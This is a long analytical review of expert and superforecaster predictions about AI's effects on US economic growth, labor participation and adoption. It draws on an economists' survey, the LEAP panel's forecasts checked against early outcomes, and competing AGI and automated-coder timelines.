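| Yearly growth 2045–49, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
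| Participation in 2050, overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Economists put the combined chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61.4%, yet they expect the economy to grow 2.5% a year, barely more than the 2.4% of the previous five years. Their forecast is still higher than most official and private ones, which are typically around 2%.

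The two answers are consistent. For 2025–29, the median economist forecasts growth of 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these forecasts by the average chance given to each scenario gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3, or about 2.5%. The forecast is low mainly because economists expect even very capable AI to add little to growth in those years. An economist who agreed with the median forecasts but was certain of rapid progress would still forecast only 3.3%.

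A percentage point of growth makes a large difference over decades. The researchers calculate that the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 on the rapid path than on the path economists expect. But the United States has grown that fast before, averaging about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973.

The effect on work would be more unusual, since annual participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had jobs. Economists expect participation of 59.2% in 2050 if AI progress is slow, so Karger and colleagues attribute the remaining 4.2 points of the fall to AI, or roughly 10 million workers. The slow-progress figure is about three points below the Congressional Budget Office's projection. If economists chose it partly because they think even slow AI progress will push people out of work, the estimate of 10 million is too low.

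The forecast for the rapid scenario implies that more than half of American adults will still be working or looking for work nineteen years after machines have surpassed people at most tasks. The survey's one direct forecast of adoption helps to interpret this. In late 2024, people used generative AI in about 3% of American work hours. Economists expect this share to be 10% at the beginning of 2030, or 24% if progress is rapid. For 2050 they expect 40%, or 62% if progress is rapid. Superforecasters expect only 33% in 2050 if progress is rapid.

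These figures suggest very slow diffusion, but they leave out jobs that AI has taken over completely, because they are shares of the hours people work. If a call centre replaced all its staff with AI, it would drop out of the measure instead of raising it.

### The reasons respondents gave

Respondents also explained their forecasts in writing. Language models sorted the explanations into themes, and the researchers checked the results. Economists' most common reason for expecting only modest growth from such powerful technology was that it would spread slowly and unevenly, according to Karger and colleagues. The economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably.

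Many also mentioned physical limits, such as the time it takes to build data centres and the supply of chips and energy. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one economist wrote. Aurora faced the same obstacle when it had software that could drive a truck but few trucks to put it in.

Government policy could slow AI's effects or add to them. Some respondents thought rapid progress would make a universal basic income almost inevitable. Economists expected one version, a payment of $1,000 a month to every adult funded by a 15% sales tax, to lower labor force participation by two percentage points. Some of the fall in participation under rapid progress might therefore happen because people can afford to stop working, not because firms no longer need them.

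Other reasons had little to do with AI. Economists cited an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change, which would hold back growth however quickly firms adopted AI. Superforecasters relied mainly on historical growth rates, and policy researchers mentioned the risk of an AI investment bubble more often than any other group. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these factors.

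### Splitting disagreement into parts

To find out what economists disagree about, Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts into one distribution and split its variance into four parts. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, a measure of spread. Some of it comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty, and some from differences between forecasters. Each of these has two parts, one about which scenario will happen and one about what the economy will do within a scenario.

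Two hypothetical pairs of forecasters illustrate this. Within any scenario, each forecaster's forecast distribution for growth has a standard deviation of one percentage point.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth without it | Growth with it | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10% | 2% | 4% | 2.2% |
| Erik | 30% | 2% | 4% | 2.6% |
| Farah | 20% | 2% | 3% | 2.2% |
| Gus | 20% | 2% | 5% | 2.6% |

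Dana and Erik disagree only about the pace of AI. Farah and Gus agree about the pace but disagree about what rapid progress would do to growth. Someone who saw only their overall forecasts could not tell the two pairs apart.

Each forecaster's own uncertainty within a scenario has a standard deviation of 1, so it adds 1 to each pair's variance. Disagreement within a scenario adds nothing for Dana and Erik. It adds 0.20 for Farah and Gus, because their forecasts for rapid progress are each one percentage point from their average of 4%, and the resulting variance of 1 is multiplied by that scenario's 20% chance.

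Uncertainty about which scenario will happen contributes *p*(1 − *p*) times the squared gap between the scenarios, where *p* is the chance of rapid progress. The average gap is two points for each pair, which is 4 when squared. For Dana, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09 and for Erik it is 0.21, so their average contribution is 0.15 × 4 = 0.60. For Farah and Gus it is 0.16 × 4 = 0.64. Dana and Erik also disagree about how likely rapid progress is. They give chances that are each 0.1 from their average of 0.2, which contributes another 0.1² × 4 = 0.04, while Farah and Gus have no such disagreement.

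The table turns these numbers into shares and adds two of the results for the real economists.

| Source of variance | Dana and Erik | Farah and Gus | Economists, growth 2025–29 | Economists, participation 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 61% | 54% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 0% | 11% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 37% | 35% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
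| Disagreement about the scenario | 2% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts comes from individual economists' uncertainty. The median economist's 80% range for growth in 2045–49 under rapid progress runs from 1% to 7%, which includes both a weak decade and a boom unprecedented in modern America. Disagreement between economists accounts for about a sixth of the variance, and nearly all of that is disagreement within scenarios. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

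### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, had compared published forecasts and reached the opposite conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and much less over how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can replace human services.

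Published forecasts seem to fit this view. They put AI's contribution to annual growth over the next decade at between 0.1 and 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Forecasters choose what kind of AI to assume. One who assumes today's chatbots will get very different results from one who assumes machines that can do all research, even if they use the same economics. Karger and colleagues accept that this explains part of the gap between well-known sceptics and optimists.

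Their survey can test the claim because it compares growth forecasts under the same scenario. Economists and AI experts assign almost the same probability to each scenario, so expectations about the pace of AI progress cannot explain why the AI experts forecast faster growth in 2045–49. By a rough calculation from the medians, the economists' growth forecast would rise by only 0.02 percentage points if they used the AI experts' probabilities, but by about one point if they instead used the AI experts' growth forecasts for each scenario. More than half of that increase comes from the AI experts' higher growth forecast even for slow progress, which may have little to do with AI. The rest, over 0.4 points, is still far larger than the effect of using their probabilities.

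In February 2026, economists on a separate panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also answered a shorter version of the survey. Their median probability of rapid progress was 20%, twice the median in the main survey, but their median growth forecast for 2025–29 was the same, at 2.5%.

The variance decomposition is weaker evidence because it exaggerates disagreement about effects relative to disagreement about pace. Farah and Gus's overall forecasts are as far apart as Dana and Erik's, but Farah and Gus's disagreement contributes five times as much variance (0.20 versus 0.04). This is because the method squares the difference within the rapid scenario before multiplying by the chance of that scenario, whereas an overall forecast already includes that chance. The real economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, which makes the exaggeration about sevenfold.

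The decomposition also misses much of the disagreement about the pace of AI progress. The researchers had asked for full ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists disagree much more about how likely slow progress is, with the middle half of answers running from 17% to 60%, than about how likely rapid progress is, where it runs from 7% to 20%. When one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the decomposition counts the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about AI's effects.

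Correcting for both problems changes the result for growth in 2025–29. The rapid scenario accounts for only 5.6 of the 16.1 percentage points of disagreement within scenarios, which becomes 0.8 after dividing by seven. The hidden disagreement about pace probably adds one or two points. By this rough estimate, disagreement about pace matters at least as much as disagreement about the effects of rapid progress.

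Both are small compared with the disagreement about growth under slow or moderate AI progress. Even under slow progress, where AI changes relatively little, the middle half of economists' growth forecasts runs from 1.5% to 2.2%. Much of economists' disagreement is probably about the ordinary outlook for the American economy, which neither Cunningham nor Karger and colleagues set out to explain.

The conditional forecasts are better evidence that forecasters disagree about AI's effects. Under rapid progress, the middle half of AI experts' forecasts for annual economic growth in 2045–49 runs from 3.1% to 10%. The economy would double in about 23 years at the lower rate and in about seven at the higher one. Because these forecasts already assume rapid progress, news of faster progress in AI would not settle the disagreement.

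Disagreement about the pace of AI progress also matters more when forecasters expect pace to have a larger effect on growth. The variance it produces is proportional to the square of the gap in growth between scenarios, and that gap is only about one percentage point in the economists' forecasts for 2025–29. If they thought rapid progress would add ten points to growth, the same differences in the probabilities they assign to the scenarios would produce a hundred times as much variance. Cunningham's claim is therefore more plausible for a group that includes people who expect explosive growth, but no group in the survey had a median growth forecast close to 30%.

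### What the survey leaves open

The scenarios don't cover how AI will develop after 2030. When two economists forecast growth in 2045–49 assuming rapid progress, one may imagine the AI of 2030 while the other adds fifteen years of improvement. The survey would then record their disagreement about the pace of AI as a disagreement about its effects. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that respondents may have filled in the details of a scenario differently. They think the effect was small because respondents' written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same direction, with respondents assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

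The long interval also hides the delay between capability and use. Two economists could both forecast 3.5% growth in 2045–49 with very different views of how long adoption takes. One might think that firms will take decades to adopt AI and that its effect will still be building. The other might think that most firms will have adopted it by 2035 and that growth will have peaked soon afterwards, then fallen to 3.5%. Some respondents did expect a temporary boost like that of the late 1990s.

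The forecasts for 2030 have the opposite problem, because they cover growth only up to the beginning of that year, while the scenarios describe the end of it. A forecast of 3.3% under rapid progress therefore covers the years before AI reaches the level described, and firms would have had almost no time to use it. The forecast is little evidence of what such AI would eventually do.

The samples are small enough to affect the headline figures. The AI experts' 5.3% comes from 47 people and has a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 7.0%, which overlaps with the economists' interval of 3.0% to 4.0%. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to experienced and North American respondents. Without the weights, the economists' forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress would be 4.0% growth and 58% participation, instead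 of 3.5% and 55%. The most heavily weighted economist counts for 6% of the group.

The survey page may also have influenced the answers. It displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that this could have kept forecasts too close to the past. If so, it would help explain why people read about machines that outperform most workers and then forecast growth rates similar to those of the twentieth century.

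Finally, economists are not practitioners. Their predictions of slow adoption are based mostly on the history of other technologies, and few have had to connect an AI system to a hospital's records or a haulage firm's depots. Executives know more about such obstacles, but their three-year forecasts don't state what they expect AI to be able to do. Surveying executives about the same three scenarios would show whether they doubt that AI will become very capable or expect little change at their own firms even if it does.

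## How the forecasts have fared: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most of the forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys cannot be checked for many years, and neither can the economists' growth forecasts for the 2040s. The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 partly to shorten that wait. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly and mixes questions about distant years with questions whose answers will be known within months. The questions cover both what AI can do and how much people use it, so readers can compare the panel's errors about capability with its errors about adoption.

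### Who sits on the panel and how it works

The institute looked for people a policymaker would be likely to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, contributors to leading AI models and think tank staff. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

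Of the 4,013 people on the institute's lists, 280 (7%) took part, a response rate as low as in other expert surveys. Others joined by different routes, such as a recommendation from someone already invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, made up 28% of the respondents but only 14% of the experts first invited. Staff of the top AI companies were underrepresented, at 8% instead of 18%. When Murphy and colleagues weighted the responses to correct for these imbalances, the results changed little. Weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured, such as how closely people follow AI news.

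Panelists receive a survey of five or six questions roughly once a month. Experts are paid $2,000 for a full year. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, while superforecasters spent 90. For most quantities, panelists give a central forecast, a figure they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a figure they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding.

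The institute specifies in advance how it will settle each question. According to the prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, it will settle the one on working hours using a future edition of a St. Louis Fed study or a similar study chosen by experts it appoints. The institute then awards prizes for accuracy using proper scoring rules, under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. One such rule squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so can expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If the same person says 90%, the expected penalty rises to 0.25. The AI Impacts surveys pay people for taking part, whether or not their forecasts prove accurate.

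Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four kinds of expert, and few were statistically significant. Groups of 60 to 120 people are too small to reveal modest differences. Still, economists on the panel don't seem to be much more sceptical about AI than computer scientists or people in the industry.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Three of the panel's measures concern capability. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems of the kind that might take a doctoral student several days. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems, and the panel forecast scores on the hardest of them. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert needs for the task.

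The table compares the panel's forecasts with outcomes. The forecasts are the experts' medians, except for revenue. The outcome for programming comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the one for time horizons from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the rest from Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, a writer on AI, is on the panel and also scored his own forecasts. In 2025 he had argued that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so a finding that forecasters were too cautious favors his view.

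| Measure | Starting point | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best score | 19% (2025) | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), best score | About 7% (late 2025) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 1.5 hours (April 2026) | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
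| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% (November 2024) | 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027, 18% in 2030 | 5.7% in 2025 |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips | 0.27% (late 2024) | 20% in 2030 | Not yet due |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| US white-collar jobs | | 2% growth from January 2025 to December 2030 | Not yet due |

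The clearest error is in the mathematics forecast. In little more than a year, the best score rose well above the median expert forecast for the end of 2030. Only 23% of experts had thought a score of at least 90% was likely by then. The median public forecast, 50%, was further off.

The programming result looks equally bad for the panel, and the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. However, according to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the test had only 15 problems, and the best models had each solved one when the survey began. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five. With so few problems, five correct answers are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by AI models. Todd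 reports a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025, which makes it less likely that GPT-5.2's result was luck.

The experts' forecasts of time horizons have not been wrong so far. They answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when they could already have learned from the earlier misses. On 8 May, METR published a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model that doubled the record to 3 hours and 6 minutes, just short of the forecast for December. The experts' longer-term forecast is at greater risk of being wrong. They gave an even chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, which takes fewer than one and a half further doublings. Superforecasters put the even-chance date at 2028, and the public put it at 2037.

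Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too low, and they may also apply to other panellists. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points when scores were growing exponentially. If a score has gone from 5% to 10%, someone who adds another five points predicts 15%, while someone who doubles it again predicts 20%. The gap between the two methods widens with each step until the score approaches 100%.

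### Use grew, but from a higher starting point

The panel also appears to have been too cautious about work, though the baseline the experts saw may have been too low. They expected generative AI to assist with 4% of American work hours in 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Their baseline, from an early version of the study, was 2% for November 2024. That estimate was later revised to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues use the midpoint of 4.1%.

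The experts had therefore predicted that the share would double. Measured from the revised baseline, it rose by about 39%, from 4.1% to 5.7%. Their forecast was too low because their starting figure was too low, even though they expected faster growth than occurred. Neither error means much while the baseline is so uncertain, because the range for 2024 alone includes both 4.1% and 5.7%.

The revision matters more for the later forecasts. The share would have to grow by about 26% a year to get from 5.7% in 2025 to the 18% forecast for 2030. If it kept growing by 39% a year, it would reach almost 30%, so the forecast could turn out too low even if growth slows considerably. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter forecasting 9% or less for 2030 and another quarter forecasting 30% or more.

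The panel's boldest forecast about use is for driverless taxis. They provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), so their share would have to slightly more than double every year for six years to reach 20%. Experts were also very uncertain about this forecast. When Murphy and colleagues combined all the experts' forecasts into one distribution, the middle half ran from 7% to 46%. The outcome will depend as much on fleet growth as on driving ability, and the driverless trucks in Texas show how long it can take to build the vehicles.

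Revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. The figures in the table are annualised, so they show what the companies would earn in a year at their current rate. Todd adds that even *AI 2027*, a scenario of exceptionally fast AI progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. But Todd himself expected the leading companies to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, and he thinks this may prove too high.

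Respondents to a separate survey about 2025 also underestimated revenue growth but were about right on benchmarks, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes that survey as tracking a worldview in which AI speeds up its own development, so its respondents probably expected fast progress. Underestimates of revenue were therefore more widespread among groups of forecasters than underestimates of benchmark scores.

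### Few effects, as expected

Most forecasters expected no large effects on jobs or output by now, and Todd, who expected the same, says there have been none. This agrees with what executives report about their own firms. The forecast was easy to get right, because employment and output in a large economy rarely change much in a year or two. The revenue figures don't contradict it, because even if every customer of OpenAI and Anthropic were American, $100 billion in revenue would be about a third of 1% of American output.

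The lack of large effects is informative because the panel underestimated how fast AI would improve. The best models passed benchmark scores that experts had expected for 2030, and customers paid more than forecasters had expected, yet those effects did not appear. Slow technical progress therefore cannot explain why so little changed, and anyone who expected such scores to transform the economy quickly has to explain the delay some other way. Part of the answer may be that the benchmarks measure something narrower than useful work. The rest has to come from the time firms take to put AI to use.

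The panel's forecasts about jobs cannot be judged yet because they run to 2030 and 2040. The experts expected white-collar employment to grow 2% by the end of 2030, well below the 6.8% that recent trends would give. Murphy and colleagues did not ask how much of the shortfall the experts attributed to AI, so even an accurate forecast would not show that the experts had understood AI's effect on employment. In late 2025 the panel also expected people with no more than a year's experience to make up about 8% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in 2040, close to the current 7% but well below the 15% recorded in 2019 and 2023. Some respondents blamed AI for the low figure and others blamed the economy.

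### How little is settled

Of the forecasts in the table, only the one about work hours in 2025 has reached its date. The others that look wrong are forecasts of a record, such as the highest score so far, or of revenue. Because a record cannot fall, a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong years before its deadline, while one that is too high cannot be proved wrong until the deadline arrives. Any early count of hits and misses on benchmarks will therefore overstate how often the forecasts were too low. This bias cannot explain why a forecast for 2030 failed in 2026, but it is a good reason not to judge the whole panel by the early misses.

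The misses are also related, because a single advance in how companies train models can raise scores in mathematics and programming at once. Two misses on benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence about the panel's forecasting than two misses on unrelated subjects. Many more questions must be settled before anyone can tell which members forecast well, or whether those who accurately predict next year's scores hold different views about 2040.

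Earlier evidence on capability is similar. In 2022 the institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, and it reports that both groups underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups did about equally well overall.

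Mathematics may soon provide another test of the panel's forecasts. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, and mathematicians had solved one of them when the panel began. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Todd thinks it is probably correct but notes that full validation could take several years. By his reading of their answers, the researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem of this kind around 2054.

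The panel has only slightly raised its estimate of AI's long-term impact. In both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The average rating among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. Such a small change may be reasonable despite the large misses, because a better score in mathematics is weak evidence of how far AI will have changed society by 2040.

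### The "23% chance" of rapid progress

The first version of the paper by Murphy and colleagues misworded one of the panel's most quoted results. It stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would most resemble a scenario of rapid progress, similar to the one in the economists' survey. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel's members would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, and the average answer for rapid progress was 23%.

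A forecast of the share of the panel that will choose an outcome doesn't show how probable the forecaster thinks that outcome is. Suppose Hana thinks that rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 70% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 10% to choose it anyway if it doesn't, so her answer should be 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10%, or 22%. Ivan thinks rapid progress is impossible but gives the same answer, because he expects 22% of the panel to be enthusiasts who will claim to see it.

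The pseudonymous blogger titotal explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and discussed it with the institute. The institute corrected the text to describe the question it had asked, but maintained that its main findings were unaffected. It had chosen the unusual question because a vote among panellists can be counted and scored, whereas nobody can look up whether progress was "rapid". titotal recommends asking directly for the probability and adding separate questions that can be scored.

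The 23% may still be close to what experts believed, which would make the original description roughly right by accident. titotal argues that the question was so long and complicated that respondents probably misread it, and many may have given an ordinary probability, though there is no way to know how many did. Wladawsky-Berger repeated the "23% chance" in December 2025, even after the correction, and other readers presumably have too. Karger and colleagues avoided the problem in their survey of economists by asking for a probability.

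Good Judgment, the company through which the institute recruits superforecasters, has also criticized the institute's short summaries. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that a February 2026 post about when AI will match superforecasters left out qualifications in the full report. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, so it has an interest in how that question is answered.

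### When the panel expects artificial general intelligence

In the spring of 2026 the institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many meanings. Its definition has these conditions:

- The system is commercially available.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional who is better than 90% of colleagues, judged by human performance in 2025.
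- It does so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Forecasters again predicted the outcome of a vote, but this time they gave a probability. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median expert's central forecast for the date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a central forecast of 2047.

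The 2050 forecast assumes that the panel will agree this century, so it is earlier than the experts' overall 50% date. Including the 20% chance that the panel won't agree, someone who holds all of these median views would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by around 2057 and a 25% chance by about 2042.

The definition is demanding because AI that falls short in even one occupation does not meet it. If AI outperformed the best accountants, lawyers and programmers but not the best diplomats, it would not count as AGI, although much office work might already have changed. In most respects, though, the definition is easier to satisfy than the AI Impacts surveys' definition of high-level machine intelligence, which includes physical tasks and has a stricter cost limit.

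The panel nevertheless gives a later date for AGI than the 2042 that AI researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence. Its definition adds the conditions that companies must be selling the system and that a majority of panellists must agree, but these would add a few years at most. The institute also reports the median answer, while AI Impacts averages respondents' probabilities for each year. The remaining difference may reflect who was asked, or how much such dates depend on the wording. AI Impacts got 2098 when it asked about occupations instead of tasks.

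## Whether more capable AI will shorten the delay

Members of the LEAP panel underestimated how fast AI would improve, yet employment and output have hardly changed. If this pattern continues, AI will keep gaining abilities that most firms take decades to use. But adopting AI takes work, and a capable enough system might do much of that work. The best-known statements of these two views came out two weeks apart in April 2025.

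### Why adoption may stay slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They separate four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption and diffusion follow, sometimes only after firms, habits or laws have changed. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up invention, but each later stage has its own limits.

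Those limits are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of the inputs in training was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which showed that the doctor suspected an infection. A more powerful model trained on the same records could have failed in the same way.

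AI also learns more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars have used a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving improves the software, but it took them over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Ordinary offices have a milder version of this problem, because much of what their staff know is unwritten and an AI system may have to learn it separately at every firm.

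The main historical precedent is the electric motor. The economic historian Paul David found that electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Owners who installed them gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

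In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. This average covers two centuries and many poor countries, so it probably overstates the delay in a rich country today. They also found that newer technologies spread faster than older ones. But the average only measures the time until a technology reaches a country, and most firms there may adopt it much later.

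### Why capable AI may speed up its own adoption

A sufficiently capable AI system might be able to redesign a workplace around itself, which an electric motor could not do. In that case, past delays in adopting new technologies would be a poor guide to the delay for AI.

The argument is clearest for strong AGI. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by members of both camps, describes it as "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. Firms already know how to give a remote employee a login, explain the job and correct the first mistakes. A system that could start work in this way would need little custom engineering, and it could learn the unwritten rules by asking colleagues.

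Even a less capable system could do some of the integration, such as writing the software that connects it to the firm's records and converting old files into a usable form. In the bakery example, AI that did the engineering at a tenth of the price would lower the break-even point from about 190 bakers to about 19.

New firms, which have no old workflows to rebuild, could also take customers from established ones. AI would then spread through an industry even if the older firms never adopted it. There is little evidence of this so far. Younger businesses use AI more than older ones, but that may be because they are more often in software or other office work. Regulation can also slow new firms, since a new hospital needs the same licences as an old one.

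If the pharmacy chain in the first section had software that installed itself in six months instead of five years, its delay would fall from eight years to three and a half, because approval would still take three years. Even more capable software could save at most another six months, unless it also led the regulator to decide sooner.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects AI to become this capable very soon. It defines its milestones by what an AI company would choose. An automated coder exists when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher exists, roughly, when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

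The table shows how the dates have moved. The first two rows come from the joint statement in Asterisk. The third, fourth and last rows come, in order, from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo's 50% date | Eli Lifland's 50% date |
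|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (previously late 2029) | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Only rows with the same milestone are comparable, but the forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Changes this large within a year show how much the dates depend on the latest evidence, though forecasters are right to be willing to revise them.

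The August update includes a simple calculation of when an automated coder would arrive. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and the forecasters assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift is 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If current uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030.

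In November, a METR report on Anthropic changed the forecasters' minds. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone sped up progress 1.7-fold. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

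Slow adoption cannot explain the difference between that forecast and the AI Impacts surveys, because both concern what machines will be able to do. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In the December 2024 survey, that date was 2042. The difference may be partly because those tasks include physical work and both surveys came before the models of 2025 and 2026, but the researchers and the forecasters probably also disagree about the technology.

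Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods rely on recent data about a single company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. In the most aggressive version of their own model, made less than three months earlier, a speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance. They could not tell which of the model's assumptions had failed.

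Outsiders cannot check all of the evidence either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz shares many of the forecasters' worries, yet in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

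Ramez Naam is much more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He looks at the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI. That length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's time horizons would predict. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has not published comparable detail. The November forecast relies heavily on Anthropic, so he and the forecasters may partly be describing different companies.

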